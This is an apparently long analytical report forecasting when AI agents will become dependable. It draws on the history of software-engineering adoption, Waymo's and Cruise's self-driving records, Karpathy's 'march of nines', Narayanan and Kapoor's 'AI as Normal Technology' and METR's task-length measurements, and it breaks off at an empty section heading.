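Agents went through the early phases quickly. ReAct fits the description of a clear solution that ends the concept formulation phase. Developers had usable building blocks in 2023, when OpenAI gave its models a standard way to call outside software, and by 2025 many companies were using commercial coding agents. By late 2026 coding agents had reached the popularization phase, because several suppliers sold them as finished products and professional programmers used them widely. Agents for most other office work seem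 to be in the external exploration phase, because companies outside the AI laboratories use them on real problems but the evidence of their value is still too patchy to end the phase.

Coding agents therefore progressed as far in about four years as the fastest technology in the study did in 11. If agents for other work take the average 7.5 years from a usable version, counting from 2023, they will be widely available in about 2030 or 2031. The full average gives a later date, 2039, because it includes early phases that agents have already finished.

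Latent demand explains part of the faster pace. Employers had wanted more output from expensive programmers for decades, and a coding agent offered it without replacing their existing tools. The agent is also a small extension of current technology, since it works on the same files and programmers can instruct it in ordinary English. But demand alone is not enough. The USENIX speaker found adoption very hard to speed up even when the largest internet companies had an "unlimited appetite" for better systems.

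Easier distribution probably explains more of the difference. In 1985, a programming method spread through courses, manuals and people changing jobs. A supplier can now release a better agent online and have customers using it the same day. Programmers could also start using agents before they were dependable, because people reviewed the agents' work. A company whose agent sends out refunds has less opportunity for review, so agents may not spread as quickly in that kind of work as they did in coding.

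The speed of agent adoption is also limited evidence because most of what Redwine and Riddle studied required people to work differently, whereas an agent is closer to a product that people buy. The nearest equivalent to structured programming is a set of practices for running agents well, such as repeated testing and limits on what an agent can delete. Boehm's reasons for delay apply to these practices with little change. If the practices began to take shape in about 2024, the range in Redwine and Riddle's study would put them in general use between 2035 and 2047, and the study's average would put them there in 2041.

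Those dates are probably too late for the practices that suppliers can build into the scaffold. Shaw includes frameworks and "tools that embody knowledge" among the modern ways of passing on design knowledge. A company that installs an agent whose scaffold asks permission before deleting a database gets that protection without training anyone. Other practices need work from each customer. Before a company can test whether its agent handles refunds correctly, someone has to write down what a correct refund is. Boehm found projects failing to write testable requirements 18 years after Hosier's advice.

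### Whether software has become engineering

Shaw (1990), in *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, concluded that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one. Four years later, Gibbs reported Shaw's view that only isolated parts of the field had reached that stage, such as algorithms and building compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Software still had no handbook of proven designs, so people repeated the same mistakes from project to project.

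By 2015 Shaw's verdict had softened only a little. In a talk reported by InfoQ, Shaw said that software was in some respects an engineering discipline, but that its practitioners could not yet consistently deliver the quality the public expects of engineers. Decades of work on development methods had helped companies manage production better but had not established the codified knowledge that engineering needs. In the slides, Shaw described guidance on design trade-offs as "largely missing", standards as relatively weak and handbooks as too slow to publish. The people writing software had also changed. In a 2015 survey of developers that Shaw cited, 48% had no computer science degree, and many more people were building spreadsheets and web pages as a sideline.

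Forty-seven years after the NATO conference, software had spread into almost every business but still had not passed Shaw's test. Agents could also come into routine use decades before they become engineering practice.

Progress was also uneven across kinds of software. Randell (2018), who co-edited the report of the 1968 Garmisch conference, wrote that the software package industry, which did not exist in 1968, had been very successful. Some large systems built for a single customer still had problems much like those of 1968. A supplier of packaged software can spread the cost of finding errors over thousands of customers, and the same should hold for an agent that does one common job for many companies. An agent that a company builds around its own databases and rules has only that company to pay for finding its errors, so it will probably take longer to become dependable.

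## Self-driving cars from demonstration to public service

Self-driving cars took 13 years to go from a convincing demonstration to a driverless taxi service open to the public. Six years later, the leading American service covers 15 cities. Forecasters who expect agents to need a decade or more often cite this history, and it is the best-documented modern case because US companies must report their crashes. The cars now injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, but they depend on remote human help. Agents will share some causes of this delay, mainly rare events and the need for human help, but avoid much of the cost and regulation.

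### From the desert to paying passengers

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held three contests for driverless vehicles. In 2004 no entrant finished a 142-mile desert course, and the best covered just over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005. In 2007 six teams completed about 60 miles in a mock town on a closed air base, obeying traffic rules among other cars. Google hired engineers from the strongest teams and started its own project in 2009.

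In 2015 a blind man rode alone in a Google self-driving car through Austin, Texas. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, the next year. In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

Car and technology executives had promised much more by then. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT, keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that eighteen were due by 2025 and that none of those had come true, even late. The 2007 contest had encouraged too much confidence. Its town had no pedestrians, and a 60-mile drive is very unlikely to expose a fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles.

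### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, competed with Waymo in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, as it should after most crashes.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

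The accident and Cruise's handling of it ended the company, but Waymo, its main competitor, kept its permits. Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. In the middle of that growth, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated".

### The services in late 2026

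Waymo operated in 15 US cities in October 2026 and listed 15 more as next, according to Hong (2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that in mid-November Waymo was giving "over half a million" rides and driving about six million driverless miles a week. Waymo announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, 14 years after the project began (Waymo, 2023). By October 2026 the total had passed 300 million, according to Fraga (2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

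This is still only about one in every 10,000 miles driven in the United States. Waymo has reached the capability milestone and, on ordinary city streets, probably the dependability milestone, but routine use is a long way off.

Other American services are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox runs in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Brooks records that Tesla's chief executive promised 500 cars there by the end of that year, and a month later spoke of doubling a fleet of about 30. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks still did not count Tesla's taxis as driverless, because a Tesla driver sat in each car or followed it. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025, a similar scale to Waymo's. Chinese operators publish much less about their crashes,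 so most of the good safety evidence comes from Waymo.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties. The comparison excludes freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

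| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated by modeling Waymo's crashes as Poisson counts, the usual model for rare events, and treating the human rate as exact.

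The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. These are the figures for crashes that injured anyone:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
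| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes are front-to-rear. In some of these, another driver presumably hit the back of the Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but outsiders can check it. The peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the method and the results up to 56.7 million miles. Anyone can reproduce the newer figures from public data, including the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. It found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the gap.

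The comparison has weaknesses. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so the analysts raised the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The five areas get very little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

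Many of the cars are also empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries. These weaknesses may change the size of the reduction, but they are very unlikely to account for all of it.

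### Recalls and the freeway ban

A low average crash rate can hide a fault that every car shares. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, because both misjudged how it would move while it was being towed. Waymo issued a recall to update the software in 444 cars. In late 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because some had driven past stopped school buses, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Austin's school district had recorded at least 19 such cases, which do not appear in the injury statistics because nobody was hurt.

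Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. It stopped driving on them in May 2026 after several safety incidents and resumed at the end of July. On 11 November, California's DMV barred it from the state's freeways because its cars had entered construction zones. The DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). About a week later, Waymo filed recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet.

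Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, where the regulator found the hazard, so its good results are not evidence of safety there. Assuming otherwise would be similar to the mistake bridge designers made when they relied on a good record with short spans to build longer ones.

### How many miles are enough

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. They used the same reasoning as the rule of three, counting each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

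That figure assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a failure rate precisely, and to show that it was 20% better than the human one:

| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
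| To show a 20% improvement (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to reach 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot programmes.

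Waymo has driven more than 275 million miles, but it still can't show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but a method that ignores fault counts the death. With one death, Waymo needs about 435 million miles to show a death rate below the national one, and each further death raises that number. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo's analysts, who plan to use local rates, agree that they have too few miles to test deaths separately.

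Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement, and Waymo has driven much further with an improvement about four times as large. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, even though it rests on only three crashes, because human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

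Waymo has also driven enough miles to compare its rate of minor crashes with that of human drivers, but the two groups' crashes are not counted the same way. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, and in 41% of its collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers do not report about 60% of crashes that damage only property. Better records of human crashes would make the comparison fair.

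Waymo's totals also combine every version of its software. At six million miles a week, a new version would need two or three weeks without a serious injury to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers on that measure. For deaths, it would need most of a year, and by then Waymo would probably have replaced it.

### What took the time

Much of the time between demonstration and public service went into handling rare events. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. This made sense for one car, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks describes a more ordinary case, in which a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot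 load sticking out. Brooks stood in the road to stop the car, and thinks any human driver would have turned around.

Engineers learn about such events mainly from driving. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that cars would improve faster in wide use for that reason. A company that delays deployment until its cars can handle everything therefore misses some of the experience it needs.

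When Waymo's software can't handle a situation, the car can stop for remote assistance. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides and one every 200 miles. Brooks had reported a belief that people step in every few miles, but the state's figure may leave out help given to moving cars. On this measure, unaided success is only a little better than one nine (90%). Yet Waymo's cars have an injury crash only about once in 1.5 million miles. They can avoid such crashes much more reliably than they can drive without help because stopping is usually harmless.

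Each new city needs its own preparation. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo will begin in Germany by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. The company then admits passengers gradually. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 Waymo began admitting people in San Diego and Tampa who had signed up. Six weeks later, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in those cities could ride. Preparing new cities has become much faster. Waymo took 16 years to reach its first five cities, then added ten more in ten months.

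Regulation explains little of the delay before 2020, because Arizona imposed few restrictions and Waymo still was not ready. It matters more now. California requires permits from two agencies, and one of them did not allow Waymo to expand from five counties to 18 until August 2026.

Cost has limited the number of companies that could last this long. Hong reports that the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether such services ever make a profit, since a taxi company saves less by removing the driver if it must pay people to help the car.

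### How the forecasts did

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions that many people at the time thought very pessimistic. In most of them he predicted that something would not happen before a given year, whereas the companies forecast that it would happen by a given year. Waymo (2025), for example, said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Result so far |
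|---|---|
| Executives, by 2017: 18 achievements due by 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis in a major US city, even with fixed stops and limited hours, before 2021 | Roughly right; public rides began in Phoenix's suburbs in late 2020 |
| Brooks: not in ten major US cities before 2025 | Right; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Brooks: no free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032 | Wrong by about eight years |
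| Brooks: not in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Very likely right |
| Brooks: a major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031 | Unlikely; almost no city has considered it |
| eWeek: a million Waymo rides a week by early 2026, if growth continued | Wrong; just over 400,000 in February |
| Waymo: a million rides a week by the end of 2026 | Very likely wrong |

Brooks had expected passengers in San Francisco to wait until at least 2032 for a ride with nobody at the wheel, but they could get one in 2024. He does not accept the prediction as a miss, because people still help the cars remotely. That is a fair point about cost and about what companies had promised, but not about when passengers could get a ride.

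Brooks's forecasts were much more accurate overall than the executives', but they were also easier to get right, because a forecast that something won't happen before 2028 is correct even if it never happens. Brooks accurately predicted how slowly the services would spread across the country but was too pessimistic about what one well-funded company could do in one city.

The eWeek forecast failed because it assumed that Waymo's growth rate would continue. Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every five months between May 2023 and April 2025. The next doubling, to 500,000, took 11 months, and Waymo announced no new figure in the eight months after that. Growth slowed even though Waymo added cities and cars and improved its software.

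### Which of these delays apply to agents

Agents avoid most of the physical costs of self-driving cars. Waymo needs another car full of sensors for each additional simultaneous ride, while a software company can start another copy of an agent in seconds. Most office work also doesn't require a permit. Agents should therefore move from first dependable use to wide use faster than self-driving cars, which have already spent six years between the two.

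Rare events are at least as much of a problem for agents as for self-driving cars. Traffic follows broadly similar rules in every American city, but each company has its own rules for refunds, discounts and missing paperwork. Setting up an agent for a new customer is therefore like preparing a self-driving service for a new city, and suppliers may get faster at it with practice, as Waymo did. However, they will still discover unusual cases only after the agent starts work.

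Stopping to request help could work even better for agents than for cars, because pausing work on an invoice doesn't block a road. But the agent has to detect when it needs help, and Wang and colleagues found that agents usually failed to act on evidence of their own errors. Companies would also need enough staff to handle surges in requests. If a shared database goes down, thousands of agents may request help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the power cut.

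Agents will be harder to compare with human workers than self-driving cars were with human drivers. Police have counted human drivers' crashes for decades, which gave Waymo's analysts a baseline, but few companies know how often their clerks issue a wrong refund. Waymo also builds the software, runs the fleet and sees every crash, whereas a company that uses an agent often buys the model from one supplier and the scaffold from another. As a result, a mistake that one customer discovers may never reach the people who could fix it.

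Agents will probably need less than the 13 years that self-driving cars took to get from demonstration to public service. Much of that time went into teaching cars to recognise what was around them, and the neural networks that made this practical arrived only after 2012. Agents can already do many of the tasks that companies want from them. A better starting point for the comparison is the 2015 ride through Austin, when a car first carried a passenger alone on public roads. After that ride, it took five years to open a small public service and 11 to reach 15 cities. Agents may need about as long after their first unattended use if their mistakes could do comparable harm, but should need much less if their mistakes are easy to reverse.

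## Forecasts that agents need a decade or more

The best-known forecasts of slow progress rest on two arguments. Andrej Karpathy argues that agents lack basic abilities and that each gain in reliability takes as much work as the one before. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations change slowly however fast AI improves. Within months of making his forecast of a decade, Karpathy was using agents for most of his own programming. His forecast therefore looks too long for software, though it may still be right for the all-round digital employee he had in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up better, but it is about how soon AI will transform the economy, which could take decades even if agents become dependable in a few years.

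### An agent that a company could employ

Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said this would be the decade of agents. He was answering people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents.

Karpathy used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive. But by "agent" he meant something like an employee or an intern, and he said nobody gave agents an intern's work because they "just don't work". In his view, they were not intelligent enough, could not properly operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and handled images and sound less well than text. They also lacked continual learning, so a manager could not tell an agent something once and expect it to remember.

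Patel asked why fixing all this would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy gave an intuitive estimate rather than a calculation, based on about 15 years of seeing how predictions about AI turned out. The remaining problems seemed to him difficult but solvable, and he said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

Part of that experience was a failed project at OpenAI, where Karpathy worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages by trial and error. Random clicking earns a reward too rarely for an agent to learn much. Karpathy now thinks the project was far too early, because such an agent needs to be built on a language model. He suspects that today's agents are also missing some parts.

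Karpathy added that reputable people had repeatedly expected AI progress sooner than it came. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of recent forecasts and found that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated progress. The leaders were a little too optimistic, and allowing six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have produced good forecasts. An average that gave more weight to recent years would probably be less than a decade, although Todd scored forecasts of AI progress in general, not of dependability.

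### How the definition changes the date

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in a blog post that Karpathy was using a different definition of "agent" from the one Willison prefers. Willison agreed that an agent able to replace a human worker and keep learning on the job would not arrive in 2025. But coding agents that were very good at running tools in a loop had already arrived, and Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before the post.

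In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity" for agents. He found that timeline less strange for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defines as AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. Mowshowitz suggested that Karpathy might count something as an agent only if it was close to AGI. That reading fits the interview, in which Karpathy compares an agent to an intern. An intern can learn almost any office job, but processing refunds requires far less, so a company could have a dependable refund agent years before any agent matches an intern.

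Mowshowitz also disputed Karpathy's reasoning. Karpathy expects AI to change about as fast in the next ten years as in the last ten, and thinks it has to improve in every area at once. Mowshowitz replied that progress is accelerating, because investment has grown and AI already speeds up AI research. Developers can also work around a single weakness by putting more resources into other parts of the system. For example, an agent that can't learn on the job can read a long set of notes each time it starts.

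The acceleration argument has held up well so far, judging by Todd's scores. It is less clear how far notes can replace learning. An agent can read the refund policy in its notes, but an intern also learns things nobody has written down, such as which customers' complaints usually turn out to be serious. Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

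### Does every nine take the same amount of work?

Late in the interview, Karpathy explained how self-driving cars had shaped his view. In about 2014, a friend who worked on Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Driverless rides did not open to the public until about six years later.

Karpathy calls the progress from a demonstration to a reliable product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he says "every single nine is the same amount of work." He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there and had more to go.

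If each nine takes an amount of work w, a system that starts with a failure rate of f₀ has a failure rate of f₀ × 10^(−W/w) after total work W. This is encouraging, because the same amount of work cuts failures tenfold each time. At Tesla's rate of one nine every 20 to 30 months, an agent with a 90% success rate in October 2025 would reach three nines (99.9%) between early 2029 and late 2030, and five nines (99.999%) between mid-2032 and late 2035. The date for five nines is close to Karpathy's decade, but three nines would be enough for many office tasks.

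Karpathy gave the Tesla figure from memory and was unsure of it. He also didn't say whether the nines counted failures per mile, per drive or per something else. The unit has little effect on how many nines a team has gained, but it changes how many the team still needs. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles has three nines per mile but only two per ten-mile drive.

Converting Karpathy's claim about work into years requires an assumption about effort. If each nine takes two years at the present level of effort, four nines take eight years. If effort doubled every year, the same work would take less than three. Patel expected the computing power available for AI to grow tenfold in a year or two, though nobody knows how much of it will go into making agents reliable.

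Later nines could also take more work than earlier ones. Engineers learn from failures, which become rarer with each nine. To collect 50 failures, a team needs about 500 runs at 90% success but 50,000 at 99.9%. The work per nine stays constant only if runs become cheaper or more plentiful as fast as failures become rarer. Tesla could collect failures from a growing number of customers' cars, but a company that builds an agent only for its own use has far fewer runs.

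### Whether software is as unforgiving as driving

Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures can do serious harm, as in production software. A mistake in the code behind a live service can create a security hole that exposes the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He makes an exception for vibe coding, his term for letting AI write a program while paying little attention to the code.

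Patel raised the usual objection that self-driving cars took so long because they have to be so safe. A human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. Karpathy replied that it would be very easy to make a catastrophic coding error every seven years. Patel added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would produce seven years' worth of human output much sooner.

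This argument is convincing for code that protects personal data or controls critical systems. It is weaker for most other code, because programmers can test a change on a copy of the system and withdraw it if it causes trouble, whereas a car crash or a leak of personal data can't be undone.

Patel also suggested that language models already have the perception and common sense that self-driving teams spent years building. If so, putting an agent into a new kind of work might be like taking a self-driving service to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still made many mistakes. He conceded more on cost, calling software "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But he expected law, insurance and public opinion to slow agents too, and wondered what people would do to them as the equivalent of putting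 traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

### What Karpathy has said since

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within a few months. Fortune (2025) quoted him in October as saying that "the models are not there". In November he still wrote 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, but in December the proportions reversed, according to Briefly's *Ex-Tesla AI head has seen a phase shift in software engineering*. By February he was writing that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports his example of asking an agent in plain English for a dashboard to analyse video. The agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems on its own, and he said the same work would have taken a whole weekend three months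 earlier.

These are one expert's impressions of his own work, and Karpathy said they came with "a number of asterisks". "Basically work" could mean 90% reliability or 99.9%. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He therefore has an interest in how people see such products, but he had changed his mind before he joined.

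Karpathy does not appear to have withdrawn his forecast of a decade or given a new date. He could keep it without contradicting himself, because coding depends less on the abilities he said agents lacked. A coding agent works mostly in text, so it can manage without operating a screen, and it can reread a project's files instead of remembering them. In January, The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reported that he thought the models' intelligence had moved well ahead of the tools, integrations and company processes around them. So, at least for programming, he now attributes more of the delay to those tools and processes, and less to the models, than he did before.

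Karpathy's later explanation of which jobs agents will take over first also weakens the "march of nines" argument. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, summarises a 2026 talk in which he said that AI advances fastest where software can check the results. He expects almost everything to become checkable eventually, though some things will be much harder to make checkable than others.

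A good automatic check can make an agent's delivered work more reliable than the agent itself. For example, an agent might be right 90% of the time, with a check that catches 99% of its errors, never rejects good work and sends failures back for another attempt. If the attempts are independent, about 99.9% of the delivered results are correct, two nines better than the agent alone. But someone has to define what counts as correct first, which is easier for a sum than for a letter to an angry customer. Human reviewers are a poor substitute. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment found and fixed fewer than half of the hidden defects.

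### Narayanan and Kapoor's four steps

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world as much, but gradually. They separate four steps, which Narayanan's World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate with programming:

| Step | What happens | Example |
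|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods that make AI more capable | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People and firms start using the products and learn how | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Firms, social norms and laws change to suit the technology | Extremely personalised software |

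Each step has its own speed limit, so a better model does not make a company reorganise any sooner. The essay's introduction, reposted as *AI as Normal Technology*, forecasts transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". The standard example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around electric power.

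The essay treats high-stakes uses separately, because safety requirements slow them down most. Narayanan and Kapoor had collected about 50 systems that predict individuals' behavior, for purposes such as assessing criminal risk, and most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

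Failures like that appear only in real use, so improvement has to wait for trials. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo cars that gathered in a parking lot at night and kept honking at each other, which nobody had foreseen. Trials should delay progress less in ordinary office work, because a supplier can correct an agent and release the new version much faster than a hospital can repeat a clinical trial.

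### The evidence on adoption

According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with more evidence that having access to AI is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

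The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guide also reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Most users had never picked a thinking model from the menu, and automatic selection removed that obstacle almost at once. The figures on working hours and doctors predate good coding agents, so they are better evidence of where adoption started than of how fast it is moving now.

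More recent evidence from programming, the field where agents spread fastest, supports the essay. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a 2026 study of 100,000 developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff, who found that coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. The agents had no appreciable effect on how much people used the resulting apps. Writing code was apparently not the main thing holding releases back.

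Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the argument but made its main exception more prominent. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they admitted that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) includes the exception in the first of its three main points, that the framework is correct unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Narayanan still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

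The argument is hard to test. The guide says that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it, because the argument is about what happens after models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to describe 2035 or 2045. Data on working hours and reorganised companies could count against their argument, but such data arrive slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A slow start is consistent with both views, so the evidence so far can't show which is right.

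The essay is most useful as a forecast of when agents will be in routine use, and people misapply it when they cite it as a forecast of when agents will be dependable. Its "decades" are the time needed to reorganise firms and laws, which could begin well after agents become dependable. The limits on high-stakes uses apply more directly to dependability, because a company can't adopt an agent for those uses until it can show that the agent is safe.

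On those uses, the essay's side has found some agreement with its main opponents, the side behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement published in November 2025, accepts that AI could still be failing at routine tasks, and be unsuitable where people need high assurance, through at least 2029. This deserves more weight than either side's own forecast, because an earlier date would have suited the *AI 2027* side better. The statement came out a month before the improvement in coding agents that changed Karpathy's mind, but that improvement was mainly in how much agents could do, and high assurance depends on how rarely they fail.

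## Forecasts drawn from the length of tasks agents can do

Forecasts of dependable agents within a few years rest mostly on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found that in early 2025 the best models succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks that take a person about one hour, and that a year later they did so on tasks that take about 12 hours. If that growth continues and failures follow the simplest pattern, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, will take one to two years. But METR's results at 80% success fit that pattern badly and suggest two to three years per nine. Forecasters who trusted the trend have predicted capability well, but they made very few forecasts about dependability that anyone can score.

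### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

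METR next fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with a low β can have a long 50% horizon but a short 80% horizon.

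The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long tasks take human professionals who don't know the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. It therefore doesn't represent 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. Nor does it mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### The readings so far

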